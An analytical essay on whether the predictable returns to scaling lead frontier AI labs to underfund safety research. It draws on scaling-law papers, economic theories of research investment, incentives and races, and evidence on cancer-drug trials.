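# Do predictable returns to scaling crowd out safety research in AI labs?

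## How labs divide compute, and the argument in outline

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They spend much of their money on compute, the processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips, used to train, test and run models. Labs use part of this compute for capability research, which is meant to make models able to do more, and a smaller part for safety research, which is meant to make them less likely to cause harm.

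One of several possible explanations for safety's small share of compute is that a lab can forecast fairly well what additional compute will do for a model, but much less well what a safety project will yield. The people who set budgets may therefore favor spending whose results they can foresee. If they do, predictable work crowds out safety research, meaning that it grows at the expense of safety projects the lab would otherwise have funded.

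### Three uses of one stock

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute into three uses. The first is serving customers, which means running finished models for people and firms that pay to use them. The second is capability research, which includes training more powerful models and looking for better techniques. The third is safety research, which is meant to make those models less dangerous. All three use the same chips, so an hour of processing used for one isn't available for the others.

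In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that it can move compute freely between uses. It also states that demand has historically exceeded capacity, and warns that infrastructure it has leased may suit it poorly if its needs change. The pool is hard to enlarge quickly because labs buy compute years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports commitments of at least $542 billion, some under contracts that last up to 20 years.

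Outsiders have only rough estimates of how labs split compute between serving customers and research. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025 are $4.1 billion for training and about $2.7 billion for serving customers. None of these figures separates safety research from other research and development.

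In the OpenAI estimate, final training runs of released models took about a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest went to scaling experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Some of those experiments are the small runs that a lab uses to make its forecasts, but the total could also include a good deal of research whose outcome nobody knew in advance.

### What a scaling law predicts

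A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its error, which researchers call loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this error from the model's size, the amount of training data and the compute used. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their errors and use it to predict the error of a large model before training it. This matters because a lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

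The best-known example comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the error, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict natural text. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the training data grow. With the fitted constants the formula becomes:

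L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed using roughly the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size, which they named Chinchilla, on more than four times the data. The table shows the formula's results for both models and for a third with ten times Chinchilla's compute, with the increase divided evenly between size and data.

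| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Error due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Error due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Predicted error (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.86 |

An error of 1.94 means the model typically gave the true next token a probability of about 14 percent. At 1.86, the probability is between 15 and 16 percent. The gain is small and expensive, but a manager can estimate its size before committing to buy the chips.

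All this is now out of date, and even at the time the formula was less certain than its precision suggested. It replaced a 2020 scaling law that implied labs should put most new compute into larger models and little into more data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that mistake to measurements from training runs that had not finished. Hoffmann and colleagues also got different results from their own methods. For a model of 67 billion parameters, one method gave 1.7 trillion training tokens as optimal and another gave 4.1 trillion.

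Li and Maddison (2026) tested the forecasts directly in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. They refitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and used it to predict runs with 50 times the compute. The formula had described the full data well, but its predictions for the held-back runs were noticeably worse. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes between updates, predicted error at up to 1,000 times the compute. Their largest run used only about a ten-thousandth of Gopher's compute, so the result supports the method more than any forecast at the scale of a current lab.

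### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Labs now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that returns at this stage follow an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after compute C, and R₀ is its starting level. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), then continued the run to 100,000. The later results were close to the curve's forecast.

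The ceiling, though, depended on the training recipe. One correction to numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some recipes that looked better at small budgets ended up worse at large ones. Labs can use early results to choose which recipe to scale, but they can't use the curve to predict where the next improvement in the recipe will come from. They can forecast only the return to scaling a method they already have, which is one part of capability research.

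The forecasts are also less reliable on less familiar tasks. Khatri and colleagues tested their models on problems from the same collection they had trained on. In a harder test, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to two training runs, continued both to almost twice the compute and tested the models on several kinds of task. Forecasts held up in mathematics but were brittle in coding and planning. An S-curve and a line without a ceiling fitted the early data almost equally well, but as training continued, one run stayed close to the line and the other flattened out. A manager who had to decide from the early data could hardly have known which outcome to expect.

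The returns to compute spent at run time, when a model is answering, are even less predictable. A lab can let a model attempt a problem many times and keep any success. In the same study, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the Chinese model Qwen3's single-attempt score on a 2024 competition exam but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. On another benchmark, it raised that chance. On the same competition's 2025 exam, similar training changed the chance in opposite directions for Qwen3 and Google's model Gemma.

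### From lower error to a useful or profitable model

Forecasting a model's error is not enough to forecast its usefulness. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cautions that error can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and Chinchilla is an example. The formula predicted that Chinchilla's error would be 0.06 lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla also scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher and a gain that the formula does not predict.

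Labs also weigh a model's error against the cost of running it. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter minimises error for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers often train a small model on far more data than this ratio implies, because a small model is cheap to run for customers.

Profit is a further step away, and scaling laws do not predict it. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense. Earning about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute is a strong reason to buy more. But that ratio is an average over one quarter, and the decision to buy more depends on what the next block of chips will earn when it arrives years later, in a market with different prices and rivals.

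### Why safety research is hard to measure

Safety research includes alignment, which tries to get a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, and interpretability, which studies how a model works internally. It also includes tests for dangerous abilities, systems that monitor a model in use, and defences against deliberate misuse. The boundary is blurred, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and Gan points out that legitimate safety research can advance capability. Any figure for a lab's safety spending therefore depends on who classified the work.

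Progress is hard to measure partly because the harm is rare. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails dangerously no more than once in 100,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Showing that a new method has halved the rate takes even more. Staged tests that provoke bad behaviour produce results faster, but researchers then have to argue that behaviour in the test carries over to ordinary use.

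Evidence that safety research works also comes late. Much of the research concerns models more capable than any that exist, so its real test will come years after the budget that paid for it. Success is also hard to recognize, because a year without a catastrophe could mean either that the research worked or that the danger was always small.

Gan's model of a lab contains something close to a scaling law for safety. A stock of safety knowledge S multiplies the risk of catastrophe by e^(−S), so each additional 0.69 of S halves the risk. Gan assumes that research adds 0.086 to S each month. Hoffmann and colleagues based their constants on hundreds of trained models, but Gan derives this one from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reads it as implying that a year's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan acknowledges that such numbers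 express judgements and are not estimates.

### The argument in steps

The case for crowding out runs as follows.

1. A lab's compute is limited in the short run, and what one use gains the others lose. This is a fact, at least for Anthropic on its own description.
2. Compute spent on scaling an established method brings a gain in measured performance that the lab can forecast. This is a fact for prediction error. For reinforcement learning it holds on familiar tasks, up to about twice the compute already spent.
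3. Managers can turn the forecast of performance into a forecast of revenue. This is a conjecture, which recent revenue makes tempting.
4. Nobody can forecast, or soon check, how much a given safety project will reduce serious harm. This is close to fact for the rarest and worst harms. It is false for everyday faults that users report within days.
5. Between two projects of equal expected worth, managers favour the one whose result they can forecast. This is a conjecture about behaviour, for which economists have models.
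6. Safety research therefore gets a smaller share of research compute than it would if its results were as measurable as those of scaling. This is a conjecture too, and a difficult one to test, because nobody can observe the same lab with measurable safety research.

Some testimony supports the conjecture about managers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas research is much harder to invest in. He said scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". Sutskever has a stake in this view, because he founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $3 billion on the promise of research. His complaint is also about research in general. If scaling displaces uncertain work of every kind, it holds back new ideas for capability as well as safety, and a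 remedy aimed only at safety would address only part of the problem.

Other explanations predict a small safety share without any bias toward the measurable:

- Spillovers: a lab pays the whole cost of a safety method, while much of the benefit goes to rival labs and the public.
- Competition: a lab that slows down for safety may lose customers or its technical lead to one that does not.
- A shortage of good projects or people: more compute achieves little if nobody has a promising experiment to run on it.
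- Safety work that pays for itself: a lab funds whatever makes its product more reliable and books it as product development, so the budget labelled safety understates the work.

Sutskever's remark that there are now more companies than ideas also lends some support to the shortage explanation, though Sutskever blames scaling for that. The explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different policies. For instance, better measurement would have little effect on a lab that already understands the value of a safety project but expects its competitors to get the benefit.

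A small safety share also does not by itself prove crowding out. In Gan's illustration, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so the amount given to safety doubles too if its share stays at 5 percent. Safety compute can grow even when its share falls. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At that rate of growth, a lab could halve safety's share of compute and still spend 50 percent more on it.

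Whether the larger amount of compute is enough depends on how safety research works. Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount, so growth alone would not speed up progress. If an experiment needs the same compute however large the lab becomes, the amount matters more. On either assumption, crowding out is a claim about what the lab would have funded otherwise. Evidence for it has to come from cases where research became more or less measurable, or where some projects were more measurable than others, while the other reasons for spending stayed roughly the same.

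## Why a firm might favour research with measurable results

Economists have offered several reasons why a firm might turn down research that is worth more than it costs. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A lab can afford only one of two projects, each costing 1. The scaling project will almost certainly return 1.3 after a year. The safety project has a 5 percent chance of returning 40 after four years and otherwise returns nothing, so its average return is 2.0. That figure includes the value of all the harm the project prevents, whoever would have suffered it.

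The lab should choose the safety project if it would receive the whole benefit, doesn't mind waiting and can bear a likely loss. Nobody knows the figures for any real project, and other figures would change the answer. The example only helps to show what has to change before a sensible firm picks scaling.

### Benefits that go to other people

*The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, a 1959 paper by the economist Richard Nelson, is about research that produces knowledge for further research instead of a product. A profit-seeking firm spends on such research until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar. Other people also gain from the knowledge, so the firm stops while more spending would still benefit society. Nelson inferred that if firms do some basic research even on these terms, society should probably pay for more. Much later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics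 of Basic Research"*, Nelson thought much of the argument had held up, but conceded that firms had managed to patent some basic results.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect private firms to spend too little on research. Firms cannot insure against its failure, and they cannot charge everyone who uses the result. Knowledge also costs almost nothing to share, so any price high enough to reward the inventor keeps some people from using it.

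Arrow's example of the second problem is the discovery that a metal resists high heat. The discovery benefits everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, as well as an inventor who goes on to test chemically related metals, but no patent law could enable the discoverer to collect payment from all of them. Selling the knowledge directly is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge its worth before seeing it and doesn't need to pay afterwards. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research.

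Safety research fits this description fairly well, since much of its benefit goes to rival labs and the public. If the lab in the invented example captures only 30 percent of the benefit, the safety project is worth 0.6 to it, much less than scaling. Scaling becomes the better choice for the lab once the lab's share of the safety benefit falls below 65 percent, and below 50 percent the safety project doesn't cover its cost.

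However, capability research has spillovers too. Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla formula, and any lab could use it. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, as Arrow pointed out. But a lab can keep a finished model on its own servers and charge for each use. Spillovers are therefore a good reason for a lab to prefer scaling to research in general, but they do not yet explain why safety research would do worse than other research.

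Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition gives labs a reason to fund only part of safety research. Customers notice when a model makes up facts, so a lab that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Making a rare catastrophe slightly rarer brings no such advantage. Trout also argues that much of the work on catastrophic risk is still basic research, in fields only a few years old, where spillovers are usually large.

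As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on biased decisions, the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this to mean that labs neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The wording of one question is weak evidence for that, and the survey does not show why labs spend what they do. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, and the article recommends compulsory insurance.

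### Results that come late

A lab may also care about when a return arrives. If it discounts at 20 percent a year, it treats 1.20 next year as worth 1 today. At that rate, the safety project is worth 0.96 today, which is less than it costs, and the scaling project is worth 1.08. The two projects have the same value today at a discount rate of about 15 percent.

A lab can have good reasons for a high discount rate. If it can earn 30 percent in a year by scaling, it gives up a lot by waiting, and in four years its models may have changed so much that the safety method no longer works on them. Many labs are also unprofitable start-ups that have to show investors rapid growth, and Trout thinks this pressure pushes care for rare risks further below the efficient level. These reasons do not apply to the people the safety project would protect, so a rate that suits the lab may be much too high for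 them. Cancer drugs offer some evidence on whether firms actually avoid research with late results.

Even a patient firm can drift away from uncertain work if it learns from experience. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of what an organisation already does well. Returns from exploration are less certain, come later and often reach some other part of the organisation. Exploitation gives quick, clear feedback, so an organisation gets better at it. This makes exploitation more rewarding, so the organisation does more of it. March warned that a firm can become so good at an inferior activity that it never learns a better one.

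In the invented example, if the lab tries ten safety projects, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten fail, even though their expected value is twice their cost. The lab would also wait four years for the results, and in that time it could have completed four profitable rounds of scaling. If all ten projects failed, a manager who set the next budget by these results would conclude that safety research is not worth funding. Even a patient and unselfish manager could make this mistake, because ten projects are too few to judge by.

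March also simulated an organisation of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 statements, each either true or false, and kept a shared code of official beliefs. In every period, people adopted some of the code's beliefs, and the code moved towards the beliefs of members who were right more often than the code was. Over 80 runs of each version, organisations ended up with more accurate beliefs when their members adopted the code slowly, because only people who still disagreed with the code could correct it. When the truth of the statements changed over time and nobody joined or left, the code's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Replacing a tenth of the members each period prevented this.

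These results support the idea that an organisation loses something when everyone quickly settles on the same view. They don't test the argument about budgets, since nobody in the simulation chooses between projects or pays for one. March relies on verbal reasoning for that argument, which is plausible but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

### Rewards for the measured task

So far the lab has been treated as a single decision-maker. In practice managers make the choices, and their interests may differ from the lab's. If the board judges a manager on first-year results, the safety project is worth nothing to that manager and the scaling project is worth 1.3.

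*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when an employer can measure only part of a job, rewarding that part affects which tasks people focus on as well as how hard they work. In the paper's first example, teachers who are paid according to test scores may work harder at the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test misses.

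In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. While the worker still puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on that task or the other. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit the bonus adds to the measured one. The numerator is therefore the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²).

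If the loss on the unmeasured task exceeds the gain on the measured one, the best bonus can be zero or even negative, even when the employer values the measured task and can measure it perfectly. In the extreme case, the two tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning an hour of either is equally tiring. Any bonus for the measured task then drives effort on the unmeasured task to zero, because an hour spent there forgoes the bonus and is no less tiring. If the job is also worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a flat wage. This result relies on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the employer asks if they have no reason to prefer one task.

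Some patterns of pay and employment fit the theory. In American fast food, owners of franchised restaurants kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchise owner already has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, whereas a bonus could tempt a hired manager to neglect it. Among firms that sold electronic components, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales. Both findings concern pay and job design, so they support the theory but don't show that it determines research budgets.

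A lab's compute is close to the extreme case, since an hour of processing can go to either kind of research. But the result applies only if managers' pay, promotion or next budget depends on measured performance. If it does, a lab could weaken the reward or give credit later. The economist Gustavo Manso has modelled contracts that tolerate early failure for this reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A separate safety team would protect its researchers' time but not their compute, because whoever divides the shared compute between teams would still have an incentive to favour research with measurable results.

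### A race between labs

Competition can reduce spending on safety even when everyone knows exactly what that spending achieves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but means the firm builds AGI later.

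When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects that achieving AGI would leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

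Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the same threshold in the number of firms. They can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can invest in both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on compute could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many labs there are.

Tan reaches a similar view in *The Suicide Region*, using the theory of investment under uncertainty. A firm that can postpone an uncertain investment usually should, because it may learn something in the meantime. Tan argues that the opposite holds in a race, because a rival may win while the firm waits, and applies this argument to the United States and China.

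Suppose the lab in the invented example captures all the benefits of safety and ignores delay, but is also competing for a prize worth 20. If spending on safety lowers its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the project's expected value to the lab falls by another 1, leaving 1.0, against 1.3 for scaling. Better measurement would not help, because the lab has already counted the full benefit of safety. It would need some assurance that its rivals will slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer course may lead others to slow down as well.

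These arguments are theoretical, and the race model depends heavily on the value of arriving first. If rivals can catch up within months, being first is worth less and the pressure to cut safety should be weaker. The race model also leaves out other effects of competition. Arrow showed that an inventor selling to a competitive industry has more to gain from cutting production costs than a monopolist does, partly because the invention would replace profits the monopolist already has. This helps explain why rivalry might speed up capability research, but it gives firms little reason to develop a safety method that nobody will pay for.

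### Different causes, different cures

Each row of the table changes one condition in the invented example and leaves the others as they were. Both figures are shown before subtracting the project's own cost of 1.

| What changes | Safety | Scaling | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.3 | Nothing needed |
| The lab captures 30 percent of safety's benefit | 0.6 | 1.3 | Payment on behalf of those who benefit, such as a public grant |
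| The lab discounts at 20 percent a year | 0.96 | 1.08 | Money from a funder willing to wait |
| The board judges managers on the first year | 0 | 1.3 | Later judgement, or a trustworthy early sign of success |
| Safety costs the lab 5 points of its chance at a prize of 20 | 1.0 | 1.3 | A rule or commitment that slows rivals too |

Better measurement would help most with the problem in the fourth row. An early test that reliably identified successful projects would let managers take credit for them and would correct the misleading experience that March described. It would not affect spillovers, and it would not remove the discount, because the benefit would still arrive in the fourth year.

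The causes can also combine. Suppose the lab captures 80 percent of the benefit and discounts at 10 percent. Neither change alone reverses the ranking, but together they reduce the safety project's value to 1.09, against 1.18 for scaling. Removing either one would put the safety project ahead again. With the stronger versions in the table, removing one cause may not be enough. For example, if a lab captures 30 percent of the benefit and judges its managers early, they would still have good reason to prefer scaling even if the lab stopped judging them early.

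### Why uncertainty alone should not deter a firm

None of the cures in the table makes the safety project less risky, which raises a serious objection to the idea that predictable returns crowd out safety research. A firm that can try many projects and keep the successful ones has no reason to avoid risky ones. It loses only what it spent on each failure, while one success may pay for all the failures, so if anything it should try the riskiest projects first.

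Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved a version of this. A searcher faces a row of closed boxes. Each has a fee for opening it and a prize whose size is unknown, although the searcher knows the odds. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, stops at any point and keeps only the best prize found. To decide on the order, Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z. If delay does not matter, z is the number that solves:

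cost = E[max(payoff − z, 0)]

E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The right-hand side is the average improvement from opening the box when the searcher already holds a prize worth z. The reservation value is the z at which this improvement equals the fee. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest z first, and to stop once the prize in hand is worth more than the z of every unopened box.

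For the safety project, 1 = 0.05 × (40 − z), so z is 20. For scaling, 1 = 1.3 − z, so z is 0.3. The lab should therefore try the safety project first. The figure of 20 is the lab's average net gain if it had an unlimited supply of such projects and kept trying until one succeeded. It would need 20 attempts on average, so it would spend 20 and receive 40.

In Weitzman's own, less extreme example, a firm can develop either or both of two production processes but would use only one. The first costs less to develop, takes half as long and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Taken alone, the first project is worth 55.5 and the second only 19.7, yet the firm should start with the second because it can still develop the first if the second fails, and need not if it succeeds.

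The advantage is small, however. Starting with the risky process is worth 56.3 overall, and starting with the safe one is worth 55.9. The difference is also small in the invented example when the lab can keep only the better result. Beginning with safety yields 1.285 on average and beginning with scaling yields 1.235, because a lab that had already earned its 1.3 would still try the safety project. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar case: the searcher learns nothing from opening the safer box first that would change the next step. The lab loses much more by never trying the safety project, which leaves it with 0.3.

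A lab can use both a safety method and a larger model, so they are not really substitutes either. This hardly weakens the objection, because when payoffs add together, a firm that is short of money should fund the projects with the highest average return for their cost, and in the example that is still the safety project. The firm can also reduce its risk by running many such projects. It loses money 95 percent of the time with one project, 36 percent with 20 independent projects, and 12 percent with 100. Arrow also noticed this, writing that a large corporation with many small projects "acts as its own insurance company", though an imperfect one.

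The argument for crowding out included the conjecture that, of two projects with equal expected worth, managers favour the one they can forecast. Weitzman's result suggests that a firm acting in its own interest would often do the opposite, so the preference would need another cause, such as spillovers or delay. If spillovers leave the lab with 30 percent of the safety project's value, the project returns 0.6 on average, its reservation value falls to −0.4, and the lab should not try it even if it has nothing else to do. With delay and a discount rate of 20 percent, Weitzman's full formula gives reservation values of −0.04 for safety and 0.08 for scaling. Spillovers and delay often accompany unpredictability, but making the safety project's outcome easier to forecast would not restore the value they take away.

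### Where the objection fails

The objection assumes that whoever chooses the projects also benefits from all of the lab's successes. A manager may run only five projects before the next promotion. If each has a 5 percent chance of success, there is a 77 percent chance that all five fail, and the manager gets no credit for other teams' successes. If the board judges each manager separately and early, every manager has good reason to avoid long shots, even though this is bad for the lab.

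This argument also assumes that projects are small. Some researchers want to rebuild AI systems so that their safety can be proved, which Trout expects to require scientific breakthroughs. If one attempt took half of a lab's compute for a year, the lab could not make 20 attempts and wait for a success. Most safety experiments are far smaller. The industry's largest investments that can't be split up are chip purchases and final training runs, and a lab has the strongest reason to want a forecast for these.

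A race also gives labs a reason to avoid uncertain research, since a rival may win while they are still searching, but it need not turn them against all such work. In a second model, March considered organisations that compete to come first. Against a single rival, a better average performance is always an advantage and variability makes no difference. Variability matters more as the number of rivals grows, because only an exceptional result can beat all of them. A race among many labs might therefore encourage long shots in capability research, where success helps a lab win, while discouraging safety research, where it does not. If labs simply disliked unpredictable research, both kinds would suffer, so one way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether labs still pursue long shots in capability research.

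The search model assumes that the searcher knows the odds and can see what is in an opened box, and this assumption fits safety research worst. If nobody can tell whether a safety method has worked, the lab cannot stop at the first success or keep only the methods that work. It can still adopt a method without knowing whether it works, but the project's value then falls from 20 to its average net return of 1.0, which is still more than scaling's 0.3. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the best order of search can change if the searcher may take a box without looking inside. A lab does something similar if it releases a model without paying to find out how dangerous it is.

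Not knowing a project's chance of success is worse than knowing that the chance is low. Two honest managers might put the safety project's chance at 5 percent and at 2 percent. On the first estimate it returns twice its cost, and on the second it loses money. Even a hundred completed projects might not show who is right, since they would produce five successes on average in one case and two in the other. Managers who disagree about a scaling project can train a few small models and check the curve. Poor measurability can therefore do harm even in a patient firm that bears risk well, because managers have no way to prove that a good safety project is better than a bad one.

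## Cancer drugs: research that takes years to show a result

Cancer research can be used to test whether firms avoid work that takes years to show a result, because the wait differs greatly between groups of patients and researchers can estimate it in advance. Before a firm can sell a new cancer drug in the United States, it usually has to run clinical trials showing that patients who take the drug live longer. These trials are short if most patients would otherwise die within a year, but take much longer if most would live another ten years.

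*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. The first enrolled men whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 20 percent of whom survive five years. It followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The second enrolled men whose cancer had not spread, about 80 percent of whom survive five years. It followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private firm paid for the first trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

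### Why a long trial puts off a firm more than it should

Patients also want new drugs sooner, so it is reasonable to do less research when trials take longer. Budish and colleagues ask whether firms cut back more than is best for society. In their model, firms might do so for two reasons. First, they may be short-termist, meaning that they discount the future more heavily than society does. Second, patents last 20 years from filing, and drug firms almost always file before trials begin, so each year of testing leaves them one year less to sell the drug without competition from copies.

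The model compares how long the firm profits from a drug with how long the drug is useful, discounting both to the present:

ratio = (1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ) × (η^t − η^T · δ^(T−t))

Here t is the length of the trial and T the length of the patent, both in years. δ is the weight society gives to each year relative to the one before, allowing for the chance that a better drug comes along. η measures the firm's extra impatience, and is 1 if the firm is no more impatient than society. If η is 1 and the patent never expires, the ratio is 1 however long the trial takes, so a delay discourages the firm and society equally. The table shows the ratio for trials as long as the two prostate trials, using illustrative values of 0.95 for δ and for an impatient firm's η.

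| | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year patent, no extra impatience | 58% | 10% |
| Impatient firm, patent that never expires | 44% | 20% |
| Both | 36% | 4% |

The two causes reinforce each other, because the patent leaves the firm fewer profitable years and an impatient firm values each of those years less.

### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from a National Cancer Institute registry covering 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. They counted a trial that accepted patients at several stages once for each stage. They found more trials for more advanced disease.

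| Stage | Patients surviving five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (returned after treatment) | Few; no exact figure | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised (not spread) | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

Among the 201 groups, those with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials on average. This relation held after adjusting for the number of patients, when comparing stages of the same cancer, and when excluding metastatic disease. However, counting trials treats an 18-year trial the same as a 3-year one, so it may understate how much money goes into early-stage research.

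The pattern could also arise because early cancers are harder to improve on with drugs, or because patients with little time left are willing to pay more. To find out whether firms respond to delay more than society would, Budish and colleagues compared private trials with public ones. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and the number of privately funded trials by 13.0 percent. About a third of the private decline was therefore not matched in public trials. All the trials that lasted more than 20 years were public, apart from six private entries whose dates were probably typing errors.

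If public funders choose the research society would want, only a third of the tilt towards quick research is a distortion and the rest is reasonable. But public funders may be filling gaps that firms leave, or testing new uses for drugs that firms have already developed, so comparing them with firms gives only a rough estimate of the distortion. About half the trials also had no record of who paid for them.

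The statistician Chris Barker objects in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* that the registry is a non-random subset of all cancer trials, and he recommends the larger ClinicalTrials.gov database. That is a fair warning about the exact numbers, but a later study of the larger database found a similar difference between funders. *Federal and Industry Sponsorship in US Cancer Clinical Trials* (Unger, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that prevention made up 4.7 percent of federal trials and 1.1 percent of industry trials. The government sponsored fewer than a fifth of the trials but about half of those on prevention. The study did not test whether delay was the reason. Firms also avoid some prevention research because they cannot charge for the result, such as evidence that a type of exercise protects the heart.

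### Blood cancers, where success shows earlier

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement used in place of a final outcome that takes longer to observe. In leukaemia, doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether a drug has reduced the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs firms may sell, has long accepted such results. In the approvals that Budish and colleagues examined, 92 percent of drugs for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53 percent of drugs for other cancers.

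Surrogates seem to have made a large difference, which suggests that hard science and low demand were not the only reasons early cancers attracted few trials. Among other cancers, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher went with roughly 11 percent fewer trials, while among blood cancers it went with about 12 percent more. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials overall. Budish and colleagues estimate from this comparison that shortening the wait by one year raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

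Blood cancers differ from other cancers in many ways, so something else could explain the extra trials. Budish and colleagues point out that among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it unlikely that blood cancers are easier to study in general, but slower blood cancers could still differ from other slow cancers in ways that affect the number of trials. For example, surgeons can often remove an early solid tumour but cannot cut out a leukaemia, so drug research may have had more to offer patients with slow blood cancers.

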